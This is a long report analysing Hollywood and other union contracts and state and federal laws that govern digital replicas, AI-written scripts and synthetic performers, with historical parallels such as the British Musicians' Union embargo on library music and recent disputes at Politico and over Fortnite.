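Many actors have complained that consent means little if a studio can make it a condition of the job. The contracts generally do not stop a producer from hiring someone else when an actor refuses a scan. Justine Bateman, a filmmaker and former actor who had advised the union on AI, was among the best-known critics of the 2023 deal.

The union can answer that the contract controls what an actor has to agree to when hired. In its 2024 bulletin, the union stresses that a producer can't order an actor already on set to be scanned, or rely on consent hidden in the fine print. Consent for one film usually does not cover the next, so a studio can't demand lifelong rights in return for a week's work. Since 2026, the producer must also have an "articulable business reason" for asking to scan someone, which should discourage studios from scanning everyone just in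 case. But the producer doesn't automatically have to tell the actor that reason, so actors may have no way to judge it unless they or the union challenge the request.

These replies only partly answer the objection. An actor who needs the work will usually sign a specific request as readily as a vague one. A ban on making consent a condition of hiring would go further, but producers would say that some parts can't be filmed without a replica. An actor who lost a part after refusing would also have to prove that the refusal was the reason.

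The same weakness affects pay, though contract minimums protect unknown actors better than consent does because they apply even to an actor who can't risk bargaining. If a producer uses a background actor's replica in a principal role, for instance by giving it lines, the producer must pay the actor what they would have earned in that role for the same number of days. The producer also can't use the replica to avoid hiring that background actor. But minimum pay for a few replica days does not replace a career in which an actor gets noticed on set and is offered a bigger part.

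The exceptions for alterations are harder to defend. Under the 2023 contract, producers can alter a performance without consent for purposes including timing, clarity, pitch, wardrobe, "an adjustment in dialogue or narration" and anything similar. Film editors have always changed performances, and a studio could not finish a film if it needed an actor's signature for every cut. But a small adjustment to dialogue can reverse the meaning of a line, and software can now make the actor appear to say the new version. The tighter definition of "scripted" will help only if an arbitrator does not read the editing exception broadly enough to cover the same changes. Even if the actor wins, the arbitrator can award only money for an improper alteration and can't order the studio to restore the scene.

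Others object to the length of the 2026 deal. RedShark News' *No more strikes?* (2026) pointed out that the union gave up the right to strike over AI until 2030 in exchange for the deal. The union can still arbitrate violations, but if a new kind of replica falls outside the definitions, as replicas made without scans arguably did, members can't strike to get the wording changed.

### Laws for performers without a union contract

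SAG-AFTRA has pursued legislation alongside its contracts, partly because a contract binds only the employers that sign it. State laws now give many performers some control over replicas, though the laws rarely set a price.

California's AB 2602, in force since January 2025, makes a replica clause in a contract for personal or professional services unenforceable if three conditions all hold: the clause lets a replica do work that the person would otherwise have done in person, it lacks a reasonably specific description of the uses, and the person had no suitable representation. A lawyer who negotiated the replica rights counts as representation, and so does a union whose contract expressly deals with replicas. A vague clause may therefore be enforceable against an actor whose lawyer negotiated it, and the law mainly protects people who sign a standard form without a lawyer or union.

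Its companion, AB 1836, covers digital replicas of deceased personalities for 70 years after death. Anyone who uses such a replica in a film, program or sound recording without the heirs' consent can owe $10,000 or the actual damages, whichever is greater. The law's exceptions for news, satire, documentaries and some biographical works are much like those in the actors' contract.

Tennessee passed the ELVIS Act in 2024, with strong support from the music industry. It extended the state's protection of names and likenesses to voices, including simulated ones. It also applies to companies that supply software whose main purpose is to produce unauthorized copies of a particular person. A record company with an exclusive contract can sue on its artist's behalf, which helps singers who can't afford a lawsuit. The company could still license the same artist's recordings to an AI service if the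 contract allows it.

A New York law that took effect in 2021 protects performers for 40 years after death and restricts the use of their replicas in scripted works. It originally let producers avoid liability by adding a conspicuous disclaimer, and the state tightened it in December 2025. Another New York statute has applied rules close to California's AB 2602 to replica contracts since January 2025. The state's Fashion Workers Act, in force since June 2025, requires a model's separate written consent to a replica, and the consent must state the replica's purpose, pay and duration. Models have no union contract comparable to the actors', so the legislature set some of the terms a union would normally negotiate.

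Congress has not passed a national law. The NO FAKES Act would create a federal property right in a person's voice and likeness, and the Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on June 18, 2026 (McDermott, *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage*, 2026). Its supporters include the American Federation of Musicians and the record companies' trade association, the RIAA (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act*, 2026). The musicians are suing two of the biggest record companies over AI licenses, but both sides want to stop outsiders from copying singers without permission.

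On September 30, Senator Ted Cruz single-handedly blocked Blackburn's deepfake bill on the Senate floor, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). One senator's objection can stop a bill from passing by unanimous consent, but it can't stop an ordinary vote. Little time remains for such a vote because this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and supporters would then have to reintroduce the bill.

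A federal law could be especially useful against strangers who copy a performer's voice, since no contract binds them. It would do less for an actor facing an employer, who can ask for permission as part of the job. The 2025 version of the bill tried to limit this by capping a living person's replica license at ten years and requiring a specific description of the uses. It exempted licenses governed by a union contract, on the assumption that the union would protect its members.

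### Equity's vote on scanning

British actors have less legal protection because Britain has no general right of publicity. They have to piece together claims from contracts, data protection law and rules against false endorsement. Their union, Equity, decided to test whether members would refuse to be scanned.

In December 2025, Equity asked more than 7,000 members working in film and television whether they would refuse digital scanning on set to win AI protections. About 75% voted, and more than 99% of them said yes. The vote was indicative, so it only measured support. Equity would have needed a formal ballot before calling on members to refuse, and an actor who refused alone could have been in breach of contract.

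Equity used the result to put pressure on Pact, the trade body for British producers, in their talks over a new agreement. The following May, Sky News' *SAG-AFTRA reaches tentative deal with studios, in bid to avoid strikes* (2026) described Equity as still pushing for transparent terms and fair pay under an enforced industry standard. The vote had shown that members were angry, but it had not yet brought them the terms American actors had.

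Refusing to be scanned costs actors much less than a strike, because they keep earning and withhold only the scans that producers need to make replicas. Petrillo's musicians likewise kept playing for live audiences while they refused to make records. The tactic would do the most harm to productions that had planned their effects around scans, and almost none to a drama with no digital effects.

It may also be short-lived. American actors had to rewrite their contract in 2026 because studios can now build replicas from ordinary footage, which an actor can't withhold without refusing to act. If the same happens in Britain, actors there would need a contract that covers replicas made without scans, and they might need a full strike to get it.

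## Machine-written scripts and synthetic performers

An actor can refuse a digital replica because it copies a particular person. A model trained on thousands of scripts or faces can produce a screenplay or a human figure that doesn't resemble any one person's work or likeness, so a studio needs no one's consent to use it. The studio can still use it to replace a writer or an actor.

The writers' contract lets studios generate scripts with AI, but a studio that hires a writer to work on one must pay as if the machine's draft did not exist. The actors' contract requires a producer to justify using a synthetic performer and lets the union take a dispute to an arbitrator, but it sets no price for using one.

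### The writers' strike of 2023

The WGA struck for 148 days, from May 2 to September 27, 2023. Most of its demands concerned pay, staffing and streaming. ChatGPT had been public for only five months when the strike began, and AI took up a few lines in a chart that the WGA (2023) drew up just beforehand. The union wanted to stop AI from writing or rewriting "literary material", to stop studios from using AI output as "source material", and to stop scripts written under the contract from being used to train AI. The studios rejected all three demands and offered a yearly meeting about advances in technology.

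In the contract, literary material means the stories, scripts and treatments that writers produce. Source material is an existing work, such as a novel, that a script adapts. In *My history with AI*, written while he was on the union's negotiating committee, John August (2023) explained that the proposal used these terms because they already had specific meanings in the contract. Minimum pay is lower for a writer who adapts a novel than for one who invents the story, and much lower for a writer who revises someone else's script.

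In The Hollywood Reporter's *Writers Strike* (2023), the AMPTP replied that AI raised hard creative and legal questions that needed more discussion. It pointed out that the contract already defined a writer as a person, so software could not earn a credit. It also said that writers wanted to use AI themselves without changing how credits were decided, which was complicated because nobody could copyright AI material.

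The union's main worry was that a studio could have software produce a rough draft, hire a writer to fix it, and pay only for a rewrite. The definition of a writer did not address this, because a studio could save money this way without crediting the machine.

The studios presented a package on April 30, two days before the writers' strike, and their next one on August 11, according to an AMPTP timeline (2023). In early September, the WGA (2023) told members that the August package was the only proposal it had received in 130 days on strike. The two sides settled later that month, and 99% of voting members approved the deal, according to Michigan Public's *Writers union votes to ratify contract, ending one of Hollywood's longest strikes* (2023).

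The union got most of what it wanted on scripts. It did not get a ban on AI training, and both sides reserved their legal rights on that issue. Meetings went from once a year to at least twice a year. The strike covered so many issues that nobody can say how long writers would have stayed out over AI alone. Few studios could have been relying on software to write scripts in 2023, so they were probably giving up future savings more than current ones.

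### A machine's draft and a writer's fee

The contract's new article on AI (WGA, 2023) begins by stating that AI is not a person and therefore not a writer, so nothing it produces is literary material. The other rules follow from this. If a studio gives a writer unpublished text from generative AI and tells the writer to base a script on it, the studio must disclose that the text came from AI. Using the text can't lower the writer's minimum pay or disqualify the writer from separated rights in the story, and the text doesn't count as source material when the union decides the writing credits.

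Suppose a studio uses software to write a complete screenplay for a high-budget film (one costing at least $5 million), then hires a writer to rewrite it. The writer's minimum pay depends on how the contract classifies the job. The minimums in AMPTP's *2026 WGA Basic Agreement Wage Rate Tables* (2026) and the WGA's *Schedule of Minimums* (2026) apply until May 1, 2027.

| Job | High-budget film | Low-budget film |
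|---|---|---|
| Rewrite | $46,152 | $30,273 |
| Page-one rewrite | $57,500 | $31,500 |
| Screenplay based on assigned material | $103,822 | $50,448 |
| Screenplay with no assigned material | $126,899 | $61,990 |

A studio can pay a writer $46,152 to rewrite a first draft by another person. If software wrote the draft, the studio owes the writer $126,899, the same as for a script written from scratch and $80,747 more than for a rewrite. If the studio then hires another writer to revise the result, that writer gets the ordinary rewrite fee.

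The rule also applies when software supplies only the story. A writer who turns a machine-written story into a one-hour script for network prime time must receive at least $47,460, the minimum for story and script together. The minimum for the script alone is $31,225.

These rules protect the jobs that machine-written drafts would affect most directly. WGA East's *Screen Compensation Guide* (2025) covers nearly 800 deals for high-budget films, and more than half were for first drafts.

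One writer told LAist that a studio can't treat AI text as something to adapt because, unlike a book, it doesn't stand on its own. If a decent AI draft saves the writer time, as a studio might argue, the contract gives that benefit to the writer, who still receives the full minimum.

Writers may also use AI themselves if the studio consents. What they write this way counts as their own literary material, so using the software doesn't reduce their pay or credit. The studio can refuse, for instance because AI text might weaken its copyright. It can't require a writer to use software such as ChatGPT to write, though it can require the use of a program that checks for plagiarism.

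The 2026 contract kept these rules. According to the text of the agreement, it changed the AI article only by adding the notice of training licenses (WGA).

### What studios can still do

The contract protects only minimum pay. A studio could offer $300,000 to a writer who usually gets $500,000, arguing that a draft already exists. The writer's agent would have to contest the lower offer.

Studios can also hire fewer writers. Suppose they want 200 screenplays a year and pay the $126,899 minimum for each. If a writer can finish two a year, the studios need 100 writers, who earn about $254,000 each. If software lets a writer finish four, 50 writers earn about $508,000 each and the other 50 earn nothing. The studios pay as much as before and follow every rule on AI. Written By, the WGA's magazine, reports that when the union was preparing for the 2023 talks, studios were already looking for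 ways to give more work to fewer writers.

Software can also replace one of the writers on a film. Studios often hire one writer for a screenplay and another to revise it. If software writes the first version and a human rewrites it well enough to film, the studio pays one writer $126,899 instead of paying two a total of $173,051. The rule protects the remaining writer's pay, but the writer who would have done the revision gets no work.

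Software could reduce television writers' pay by shortening their jobs. The screenplay fee does not depend on how long the writing takes, but television writers in a writers' room are paid by the week. For a writer-producer, the minimum is $9,223 a week for a job of 20 weeks or more and $10,254 a week for one of 10 to 19 weeks. Cutting a 20-week job to 12 weeks would lower the writer's minimum pay from $184,460 to $123,048, since the higher weekly rate makes up only a small part of the loss.

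The AI article does not expressly forbid a studio from filming an AI-written script without hiring any writer. The union's summary says that AI "can't write or rewrite literary material", but this is true mainly because the contract's definition of literary material excludes anything AI writes. On a series, the staffing minimums would usually still require human writers. On a film, a studio would hire a writer mainly to get a better script, and secondarily to secure copyright. If nobody owns the copyright in an AI-written plot and dialogue, another company might be free to reuse them.

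The rules on pay and credit also apply only to AI text that has not been "previously published or exploited", according to the contract article reproduced in *What the 2023 Hollywood Writers’ Agreement Says About the Use of AI* (2023). Studios promise not to publish AI text to get around the rules. But if someone else publishes an AI-written novel and a studio buys the film rights, the writer who adapts it may get only the $103,822 minimum for a screenplay based on assigned material, and may lose some rights in the story.

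Violations may be hard to find. A writer who receives 20 pages of story notes may be unable to tell that an executive generated them with AI. The WGA's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a guide the union updated in November, asks members to report any AI material they receive and any request to use AI. It also tells them to refuse when a studio asks to transcribe a pitch meeting with AI, because a transcript would give the studio free written material.

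### Synthetic performers from 2023 to 2026

The actors could not use the writers' method, because a producer who casts a synthetic performer may not hire anyone for the part. There is no fee to protect. Their 2023 contract instead required the producer to notify the union and bargain over "any appropriate considerations". The notice-and-bargain clause applied when all of the following were true, according to the Association of Talent Agents:

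- generative AI created the figure;
- the producer had hired no human for the role;
- the figure was meant to look like a real performer and clearly did;
- viewers could not identify it as any particular performer;
- no human supplied its voice.

This definition excludes cartoons, obvious monsters and, as in the advertisers' contract, synthetic faces with human voices. If viewers can recognize a real actor in a synthetic figure, the rules on replicas may apply instead.

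The 2023 clause required producers to notify the union when they planned to use a synthetic performer and let the union ask for money, but it set no standard for when they could use one. A producer who heard the union's proposals and rejected them all might have complied.

The 2026 contract keeps the definition and adds a standard. Producers accept a principle "strongly favoring human performances". They say they do not intend to use a synthetic performer in a human role that a human would otherwise play unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film or series. They must also follow a strict schedule for notice and bargaining. If a producer violates these commitments, the union can seek damages in arbitration, and the damages may exceed what a human would have earned.

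The wording about intentions is weaker than a ban, because a studio could say that it had no such intention in May 2026 and changed its mind later. The union would answer that the statement is a commitment, since the contract provides for damages if a producer breaks it. An arbitrator would probably agree with the union, because otherwise the damages provision would have little purpose.

The most important addition may be the requirement that a producer show that a synthetic performer adds significant value beyond what a digital replica of a real performer could add. If a character falls from a helicopter, for example, a producer could argue that the scene is too dangerous for any stunt performer. That might be enough if synthetic performers were compared only with live actors, but a replica could also be used for the fall. SAG-AFTRA's Crabtree-Ireland told TheWrap that replicas and synthetic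 performers differ very little in what they can do. The main difference is that a replica is based on a real performer, who must consent and be paid.

### A test without a definition

The contract does not define "significant additional value". Crabtree-Ireland argues that this helps the union, because a company that can't predict what an arbitrator will decide takes a risk each time it uses a synthetic performer. He also expects notice, bargaining and any arbitration to take about a month. A producer would have to allow for that time when booking stages, locations and crew.

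A rough inequality shows when the risk would deter a producer. The producer goes ahead if

S > qD + c

S is what the producer saves by using a synthetic performer, D is the damages an arbitrator might award, q is the chance that the producer has to pay them, and c is the cost of the delay. Suppose a role would pay a human $20,000, and generating it saves another $40,000 in travel and shooting time, so S is $60,000. If damages could never exceed the actor's pay, the producer would come out $40,000 ahead, before the cost of delay, even if it were certain to lose. If D is $150,000 and q is 50%, the expected penalty is $75,000, which is more than the producer saves. If q is 30%, the expected penalty drops to $45,000, and the producer might go ahead. These figures are invented, but they show why the union wanted damages without a fixed limit.

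But the contract doesn't guarantee large damages. An arbitrator could still award only the pay an actor lost. The union may have trouble proving a bigger loss, since it's hard to say how much one synthetic waiter in one film harmed its members as a group.

The delay will deter some producers more than others. A month's wait is a serious problem for a television episode that begins shooting in two weeks, but a studio that plans a film a year ahead can notify the union early and lose almost no time.

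Some of the union's members think the phrase is too vague to hold up and expect studios to test it, according to RedShark News. A studio could argue that saving money is itself valuable because the savings could pay for better effects or another week of filming. The advertisers' contract largely rules out that argument by barring the use of synthetic performers to save money. The talent agents' summary of the film and television terms mentions no similar restriction. The words "value to the motion picture" suggest value that appears on the screen, and the principle favoring human performances also helps the union, but a studio could still make a respectable case.

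The uncertainty may also make the union hesitate to take a doubtful case to arbitration, because a loss would give every studio an example to cite. Over time, studios will learn from rulings and settlements which uses are safe, and can plan around them. Ivy Kagen Bierman, an entertainment lawyer at Loeb & Loeb, sees this gradual process as an advantage because the two sides can work out the rules on real projects and write firmer ones into the next contract. But if the early cases go badly for the actors, the firmer rules will favor the studios.

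The studios could accept this clause more easily than the "Tilly tax" because it imposed no fee and its vague standard left them free to argue later that a particular use was worthwhile.

### Casting Tilly Norwood

Tilly Norwood, a character the production company Particle6 introduced in 2025 as an AI actress, is the obvious test of the phrase. SAG-AFTRA objected that the software behind the character was trained on real performers' work without permission or pay. The film announced for the character in July 2026 will test the clause only if a signatory produces it and the character's voice is also synthetic.

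Suppose a studio bound by the contract wants to cast Norwood as a waitress in a romantic comedy. Thousands of actors could play the part, and a replica of any of them could do whatever the software can. The producer would have little to offer except lower costs, so a clause that can't prevent this casting would prevent few others.

The case is harder if the character is an AI actress who becomes famous. Crabtree-Ireland mentioned synthetic characters among the reasons producers give for wanting to use the technology. The studio could say that a real synthetic performer adds something no human can. The union could reply that humans have played robots since the first films about them, and that a replica could look just as artificial.

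Publicity is an even harder case, because a studio might want Norwood for the people who have heard of the character and would buy tickets out of curiosity. Neither an unknown actor nor a replica of one could bring that audience. If an arbitrator accepts fame as "significant additional value", the exception will grow as synthetic performers become better known. Companies would then have a reason to promote a few of them as stars before asking to cast them. The union should want to limit the phrase to what a performance adds to the story, but the contract doesn't appear to include that limit.

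The clause covers minor parts but protects them less well in practice. The union, the press and the public would notice a synthetic star, but they might not notice a synthetic hotel clerk with two lines, so the union would depend on the producer to report it. The damages for one such role might also be too small to justify a hearing. Actors early in their careers depend on these parts.

### The directors' terms

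The Directors Guild of America (DGA) got AI terms before the writers or the actors did. Its 2023 contract was the first in Hollywood to expressly bar studios from giving a director's creative work to generative AI, according to RedShark News. The guild's new terms took effect on July 1, 2026. Jackson Lewis' *AI Stays at Center Stage at Entertainment Industry Collective Bargaining Talks* (2026) reports that they reinforce the director's creative authority over AI-generated footage. Studios must also disclose more about their use of AI and their licensing of directors' work for training, and they will pay for a program that teaches directors to use the technology.

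The directors thus protected control over the work, while the writers protected a fee. Protecting control suits a job that is hard to divide. A film normally has one director, so a studio can't save money by hiring fewer. If software generates a battle scene that a crew would once have filmed, somebody still has to decide how it should look, and the contract supports the director's claim to make that decision.

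Directors' authority over AI footage does much less for the DGA's other members, such as the assistant directors and unit production managers who schedule the shooting and run the set. If a studio generates a scene instead of filming it, the director keeps full control of the scene, but these colleagues may lose several weeks' work because there is no set to run. Directors could lose jobs too if studios make fewer films and series, which RedShark News reported was already a serious concern for the DGA.

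Training may help some of these people move to other work, as some synthesizer players did in the 1980s. But it can't ensure that studios will need as many trained people as they once employed on sets.

### When generation costs almost nothing

The writers' fee rule is more likely to hold through 2030 because it doesn't depend on how good the software is or what it costs. A studio that hires a writer to rewrite an AI script for a high-budget film in the last year of the contract will owe at least $138,665, even if the draft cost a few cents to produce. The union has to prove that a machine wrote the draft and that the studio paid too little, and an arbitrator can decide both without judging the draft's value.

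But a fixed fee can also encourage studios not to hire a writer. At first, an AI draft may need months of rewriting, and $126,899 is a reasonable price for that work. If the drafts improve until they need only a week's work, the studio must apparently still pay the full minimum or do without a writer. Petrillo's television levy had a similar weakness, since a producer who hired no union musicians owed nothing. If studios come to think a machine's script is good enough to shoot, the writers' rule will do little for film writers unless copyright law or the next contract gives studios another reason to hire them.

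The actors' clause covers that more dangerous case, in which the producer hires nobody. Producers will have more reason to break it as costs fall. Actors' minimum pay rises 3% a year under the 2026 contract, while the price of generating a synthetic performer is likely to drop, so the saving on each role should grow. By 2029, producers may be willing to pay damages that deterred them in 2026.

The comparison with replicas should hold up better than the rest of the clause, because advances that make synthetic performers more convincing do the same for replicas. Better software therefore does not by itself strengthen a producer's case, but a ruling that low cost or fame counts as value would. If arbitrators reject both, the clause could keep synthetic performers rare even when they are cheap and look perfect. If they accept either, the actors will have little left to enforce before 2030 and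 will have to go back to asking for a price.

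## Where the agreements do not reach

A union contract binds only the employers that signed it. It also works only if the union finds out about violations and the employers keep making films and programs. The terms on replicas, machine-written scripts and synthetic performers have the same weaknesses as every earlier agreement. Producers were recording music abroad to avoid union rules long before they could generate it with AI.

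### The embargo on library music

Library music publishers record short pieces in advance and license them as themes or background music for programs. Broadcasters can use the same recording for decades. The British Musicians' Union thought each recording would reduce its members' future work, and from 1965 to 1978 it forbade them to record library music. *Under suspicion* (Roy, 2023) reconstructs the dispute from the union's archive.

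The union had tried regulation first. Until 1962 it had agreements with several London publishers that let members record for them if a written contract named the purpose of the recording and ruled out other uses. Members could not record incomplete pieces, which film editors liked being able to fit to a scene. These terms did not suit the publishers, who earned their money from reuse. By the 1950s Boosey & Hawkes and Francis, Day & Hunter were recording in continental Europe to avoid the rules. Recording there was also cheaper, and the managing director of Boosey & Hawkes called British musicians' fees "monstrously exaggerated".

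The union ended the agreements in November 1962, mainly because it could not control where the recordings went. Library sessions continued, so in October 1965 the union announced a total embargo. The ban applied to composers and arrangers as well as players, and members also broke it if a foreign orchestra recorded their music. The union could fine offenders, suspend them for a year or expel them. Expulsion was a serious threat because the BBC employed more musicians than anyone else in the country and hired only union members.

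Publishers took their sessions to Cologne, Munich, Brussels and cities in the Netherlands and Switzerland. In August 1965 the Daily Mail reported that German musicians in Stuttgart had recorded the opening music for BBC television news, and that the theme of the serial *Compact* came from Paris. American television producers had also used foreign music to avoid the AFM's 1951 levy. Petrillo had been luckier in 1942, when the war kept American record companies from moving their sessions to Europe.

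Some library sessions stayed in London but were hidden from the union. The composer Alan Hawkshaw remembered recording in the basement studio of KPM, one of the main publishers, and worrying that Don Smith, the union's sessions organizer, would walk in. Musicians nicknamed Smith "Dr. Death" and made up an excuse when he appeared. The union asked members to report suspicious sessions, but doing so meant giving up work and informing on colleagues.

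One such report survives, from October 1968. A string player named J. Glazier wrote that an orchestra at Chappell's studio had recorded about 12 minutes of music in three hours, in untitled sections marked A to K, which sounded like library music. The union investigated and found that the 28 or so musicians had been recording the score of *Zeta One*, a science-fiction comedy, so even a willing informer and good clues had led it to the wrong session. Johnny Hawksworth, who ran the session, then telephoned the union at least twice to invite it to his next ones. He was also making a great deal of library music at the time, and Roy suggests that his film work helped him hide it.

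London musicians bore most of the burden of a policy set by the national leadership, and some of them petitioned against it in 1971. The union resumed talks with publishers that year, but it still wanted limits on how broadcasters used the recordings, and the publishers would not accept those limits.

In June 1975 the union made an exception and let ATV Music, which belonged to a commercial television company, record a music library with union players in Britain and license it to others. ATV accepted limits that the publishers had refused, such as a ban on licensing the recordings for cinema films or as a replacement for live musicians in theaters. ATV's head of music also chaired the union's executive committee. In January 1976 the London branch voted 85 to 1 to ask that every publisher get the same terms, and that broadcasters use only library music recorded by members.

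KPM and two other publishers used the ATV agreement as a precedent and signed their own on July 1, 1978. Ten companies had agreements by the autumn. The basic rate was £35 per player for a three-hour session, so an orchestra of 28 cost £980. The publisher could record up to 20 minutes of music in each session.

The embargo failed because publishers could easily replace the musicians who observed it, and broadcasters kept buying the recordings. The union repeatedly asked the BBC to use less library music, but Roy records no promise that it would. Pressure on the buyer might have worked better. In the 1940s, AFM musicians at WNEW got imported British records off the air by briefly striking at the station. By 1978 synthesizers and home studios were starting to take over library music, and Roy concludes that the change of policy came too late for many members. Nobody knows how many sessions musicians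 lost to the embargo, since lower fees would have drawn some of the work abroad anyway.

### AI companies and foreign producers outside the contracts

A company that has never signed a union contract can generate an entire cast without telling anyone. If it sells the film to a streaming service, the service gets synthetic performers without producing anything itself. The 2026 actors' clause deals with what signatories produce. The union could argue that a studio had really commissioned such a film, but it would have to show that the studio was involved before the film was finished.

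Games are already moving this way. In April 2026 Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, let people who build their own games inside *Fortnite* add AI characters that talk with players, according to Carcasole's *SAG-AFTRA Files Unfair Labor Practice Charge Over AI Darth Vader In Fortnite*. The characters use a Google language model and voices from ElevenLabs, a synthetic speech company. SAG-AFTRA can bargain with Epic, but it can hardly organize every hobbyist who wants to add one of these characters.

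Foreign companies are another problem. During the 2024–25 video game strike, some English-language voice actors also refused to work for HoYoverse, the Chinese company behind *Genshin Impact*, until it signed with SAG-AFTRA. HoYoverse began recasting roles in March 2025 and continued after the main strike ended. By that spring, some actors were urging the union to settle because, they said, big game companies were looking for voices outside the United States. The union also accused a signatory, Formosa Interactive, of moving a game to a shell company so that it could hire nonunion performers. Formosa denied undermining anyone's union rights.

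Film studios can move production abroad without breaking any agreement. SAG-AFTRA's rules require members to work under a union contract anywhere in the world, so an American star filming in Budapest is still covered. The 2026 contract makes shooting abroad easier. According to the Association of Talent Agents, a producer can swap an American holiday for a local one, and actors who relocate can get two months of their housing allowance in advance. But the producer will usually fill the small parts with local actors, whom an American contract would have protected most.

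So far, the AI clauses add little to the cost of filming in the United States, and they are unlikely to make a studio leave. Wages, exchange rates and tax credits matter more. California raised its annual film tax credits from $330 million to $750 million in 2025 to compete with other states and countries.

### Micro-dramas

SAG-AFTRA has a separate contract for micro-dramas, the very short serials shot vertically for phones. It covers productions costing less than $300,000, according to World Screen's *SAG-AFTRA Sets Verticals Agreement for Micro-Dramas*. It sets minimum day rates, requires contributions to the pension and health plans, and regulates the reuse of performances (James, 2026, *SAG AFTRA Releases Vertical Series Agreement for Microdrama Productions*). These terms apply only to producers who sign the contract.

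The actors got much less from the big studios. Under the 2026 contract, if an AMPTP company starts making micro-dramas "on more than an experimental basis", the union may ask for a meeting about terms. If the meeting produces no agreement, the union may publish recommendations for actors negotiating for themselves. Until then, a studio's micro-dramas fall under older terms for internet programs, which leave pay to individual bargaining. A small company that signs the union's micro-drama contract owes a minimum day rate, while a major studio making the same kind of show does not.

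Internet programs also looked minor in 2007, when the writers went on strike to have them covered. Micro-dramas may never grow as streaming did, but producers who need hundreds of cheap scenes for a small screen have good reason to try AI-generated actors early. Until 2030, the actors' union has only the right to discuss the format.

### Detecting AI use

Don Smith could walk into a studio and count the players, but a visitor can't see that a showrunner has asked a chatbot to rewrite a scene. The union can learn of it from members, notices the contract requires the company to send, company records, or the finished work.

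American employers must give a union the information it needs to enforce its contract, but the union has to know roughly what to ask for. Audits are better at finding unpaid money than undisclosed use of software. According to the Writers Guild of America, the writers' 2026 contract funds joint audits of residuals with the other Hollywood guilds and requires the major studios to report foreign and domestic revenue separately. An auditor can compare a sale with the residual owed on it, but a studio that trains its own model on old scripts makes no sale to check.

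Members may keep quiet for the same reasons as the musicians in KPM's basement. A writer who has used AI without the studio's consent won't report it, and a writer who suspects an executive of using it may say nothing in the hope of working for that executive again. AI-text detectors make too many mistakes to prove a case on their own. The easiest uses to catch are therefore those the company releases to the public, especially if they contain errors.

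### Politico's AI products

Journalists at Politico, whose union is part of the NewsGuild, brought one of the first American arbitrations over AI. Their first contract, from 2024, requires 60 days' notice and good-faith bargaining before the company introduces AI tools that would materially change journalists' duties or could lead to layoffs. It also requires AI used in newsgathering to meet the company's ethical standards and have human oversight.

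The dispute concerned two products. One posted live summaries of the 2024 Democratic convention and the vice-presidential debate near the top of Politico's home page. No editor checked them, and the company left factual errors uncorrected. The other, Capitol AI Report-Builder, let subscribers to Politico's professional service generate 500-word policy reports that cited journalists' articles. No editor checked those reports either. Politico had given the union neither notice nor a chance to bargain over either product, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025).

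The union began filing grievances in August 2024, and the arbitrator ruled for it on November 26, 2025. He found that Politico had broken the notice, bargaining and oversight terms. He also wrote that AI, as Politico had used it, "cannot yet rival the hallmarks of human output". The two sides then spent months negotiating a remedy. NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools* (2026) reports that the company will close the report builder and not bring back the live summaries.

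This is a much better result than a union usually gets from a notice-and-bargain clause. The employer withdrew both products, though the union announced no payment to its members. Most of the public details come from the union, and Ponsford (2025), in *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published ‘glaring errors’*, also relied on it for the findings.

The journalists had several advantages that screenwriters and actors often lack. They could read the AI's mistakes on their own employer's website. They had steady jobs with one company, so a union officer could ask colleagues what had happened. Politico had also given no notice, which is easier to prove than bargaining in bad faith.

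A more careful employer could probably have launched similar products if it had given 60 days' notice, bargained in good faith and assigned editors to check the output. The checking would have given the journalists some work, but the contract, as the union describes it, does not give them a veto. The arbitrator's comment about quality will become less useful as the software improves. The notice requirement should stay useful longer because it does not depend on how good the software is.

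The delay also matters. The ruling came long after the convention and the election, and the report builder was apparently still running when the parties agreed to close it. An employer that expects a product to earn most of its money in the first year might risk losing an arbitration in the second.

### Darth Vader in *Fortnite*

On May 19, 2025, SAG-AFTRA filed a charge with the National Labor Relations Board over the AI Darth Vader that had appeared in *Fortnite* that month. The charge was against Llama Productions, the Epic subsidiary that hires the game's performers. The two sides were still bargaining over a new contract, and American law normally forbids an employer to change working conditions on its own during bargaining until the talks reach a deadlock.

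The charge was that Llama had given no notice and had refused to bargain in good faith, the Associated Press reported in *Actors charge “unfair” use of AI for Darth Vader’s voice in Fortnite*. SAG-AFTRA said, however, that it supported the right of performers and their estates to license replicas.

A charge starts a long process. One of the board's regional offices investigates and can issue a formal complaint. A judge then hears the case, and the losing side can appeal to the board. The board can order an employer to bargain, undo the change and pay lost wages, but it can't fine anyone. For most of 2025 it also had too few members to decide cases.

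No ruling followed. *SAG-AFTRA Reportedly Drops Complaint Against Fortnite Over AI Darth Vader Voice* (2025), a post on the blog Gaming Amigos, reports that the union had dropped the charge by the end of July. The post relied on posts on X, and neither the union nor Epic had confirmed the withdrawal, so this is weak evidence. The timing is plausible, though, because members ratified the new video game contract on July 9, and unions often withdraw pending charges when they settle.

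If the report is right, the legal question remains open. The new contract's consent rule would not have prevented the Vader voice, because Jones's family had agreed to it.

### Employment since 2022

Work in American film and television has fallen sharply, particularly in Los Angeles. FilmLA, which handles filming permits there, counts a "shoot day" each time a crew films at one location for all or part of a day.

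| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoot days on location in Los Angeles (FilmLA) | 36,792 in 2022 | 19,694 in 2025 | −46% |
| Motion picture jobs in Los Angeles County (federal data) | About 142,000 at the end of 2022 | About 100,000 at the end of 2024 | −30% |
| Television writing jobs (WGA West) | 3,138 in the 2022–23 season | 1,819 in the 2023–24 season | −42% |

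These figures measure different things. Shoot days include commercials and reality shows but leave out filming on studio lots. The 2023–24 television season also began during the writers' strike, which accounts for some of the missing jobs.

AI can't have caused much of the early decline. Streaming services ordered many series to attract subscribers until early 2022, when Netflix lost subscribers and investors began to demand profits. The cable channel FX counted about 600 scripted English-language series on American television in 2022 and 516 in 2023. Hardly any studio could have replaced writers or actors with software on that scale in 2023, and the writers' losses came in the first season after their new contract restricted its use.

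Relocation also explains part of the decline in American production. ProdPro, a company that tracks productions, estimated that American production in the second quarter of 2024 was about 40% below its level two years earlier, while production worldwide was down about 20%. If the United States had kept its share of the world total, its production would also have fallen by about 20%. By this rough calculation, half of the American decline reflected the worldwide cutback and the other half a shift to other countries. The quarter was unusual, however, because studios were still recovering from the strikes and were worried about another by film crews that summer.

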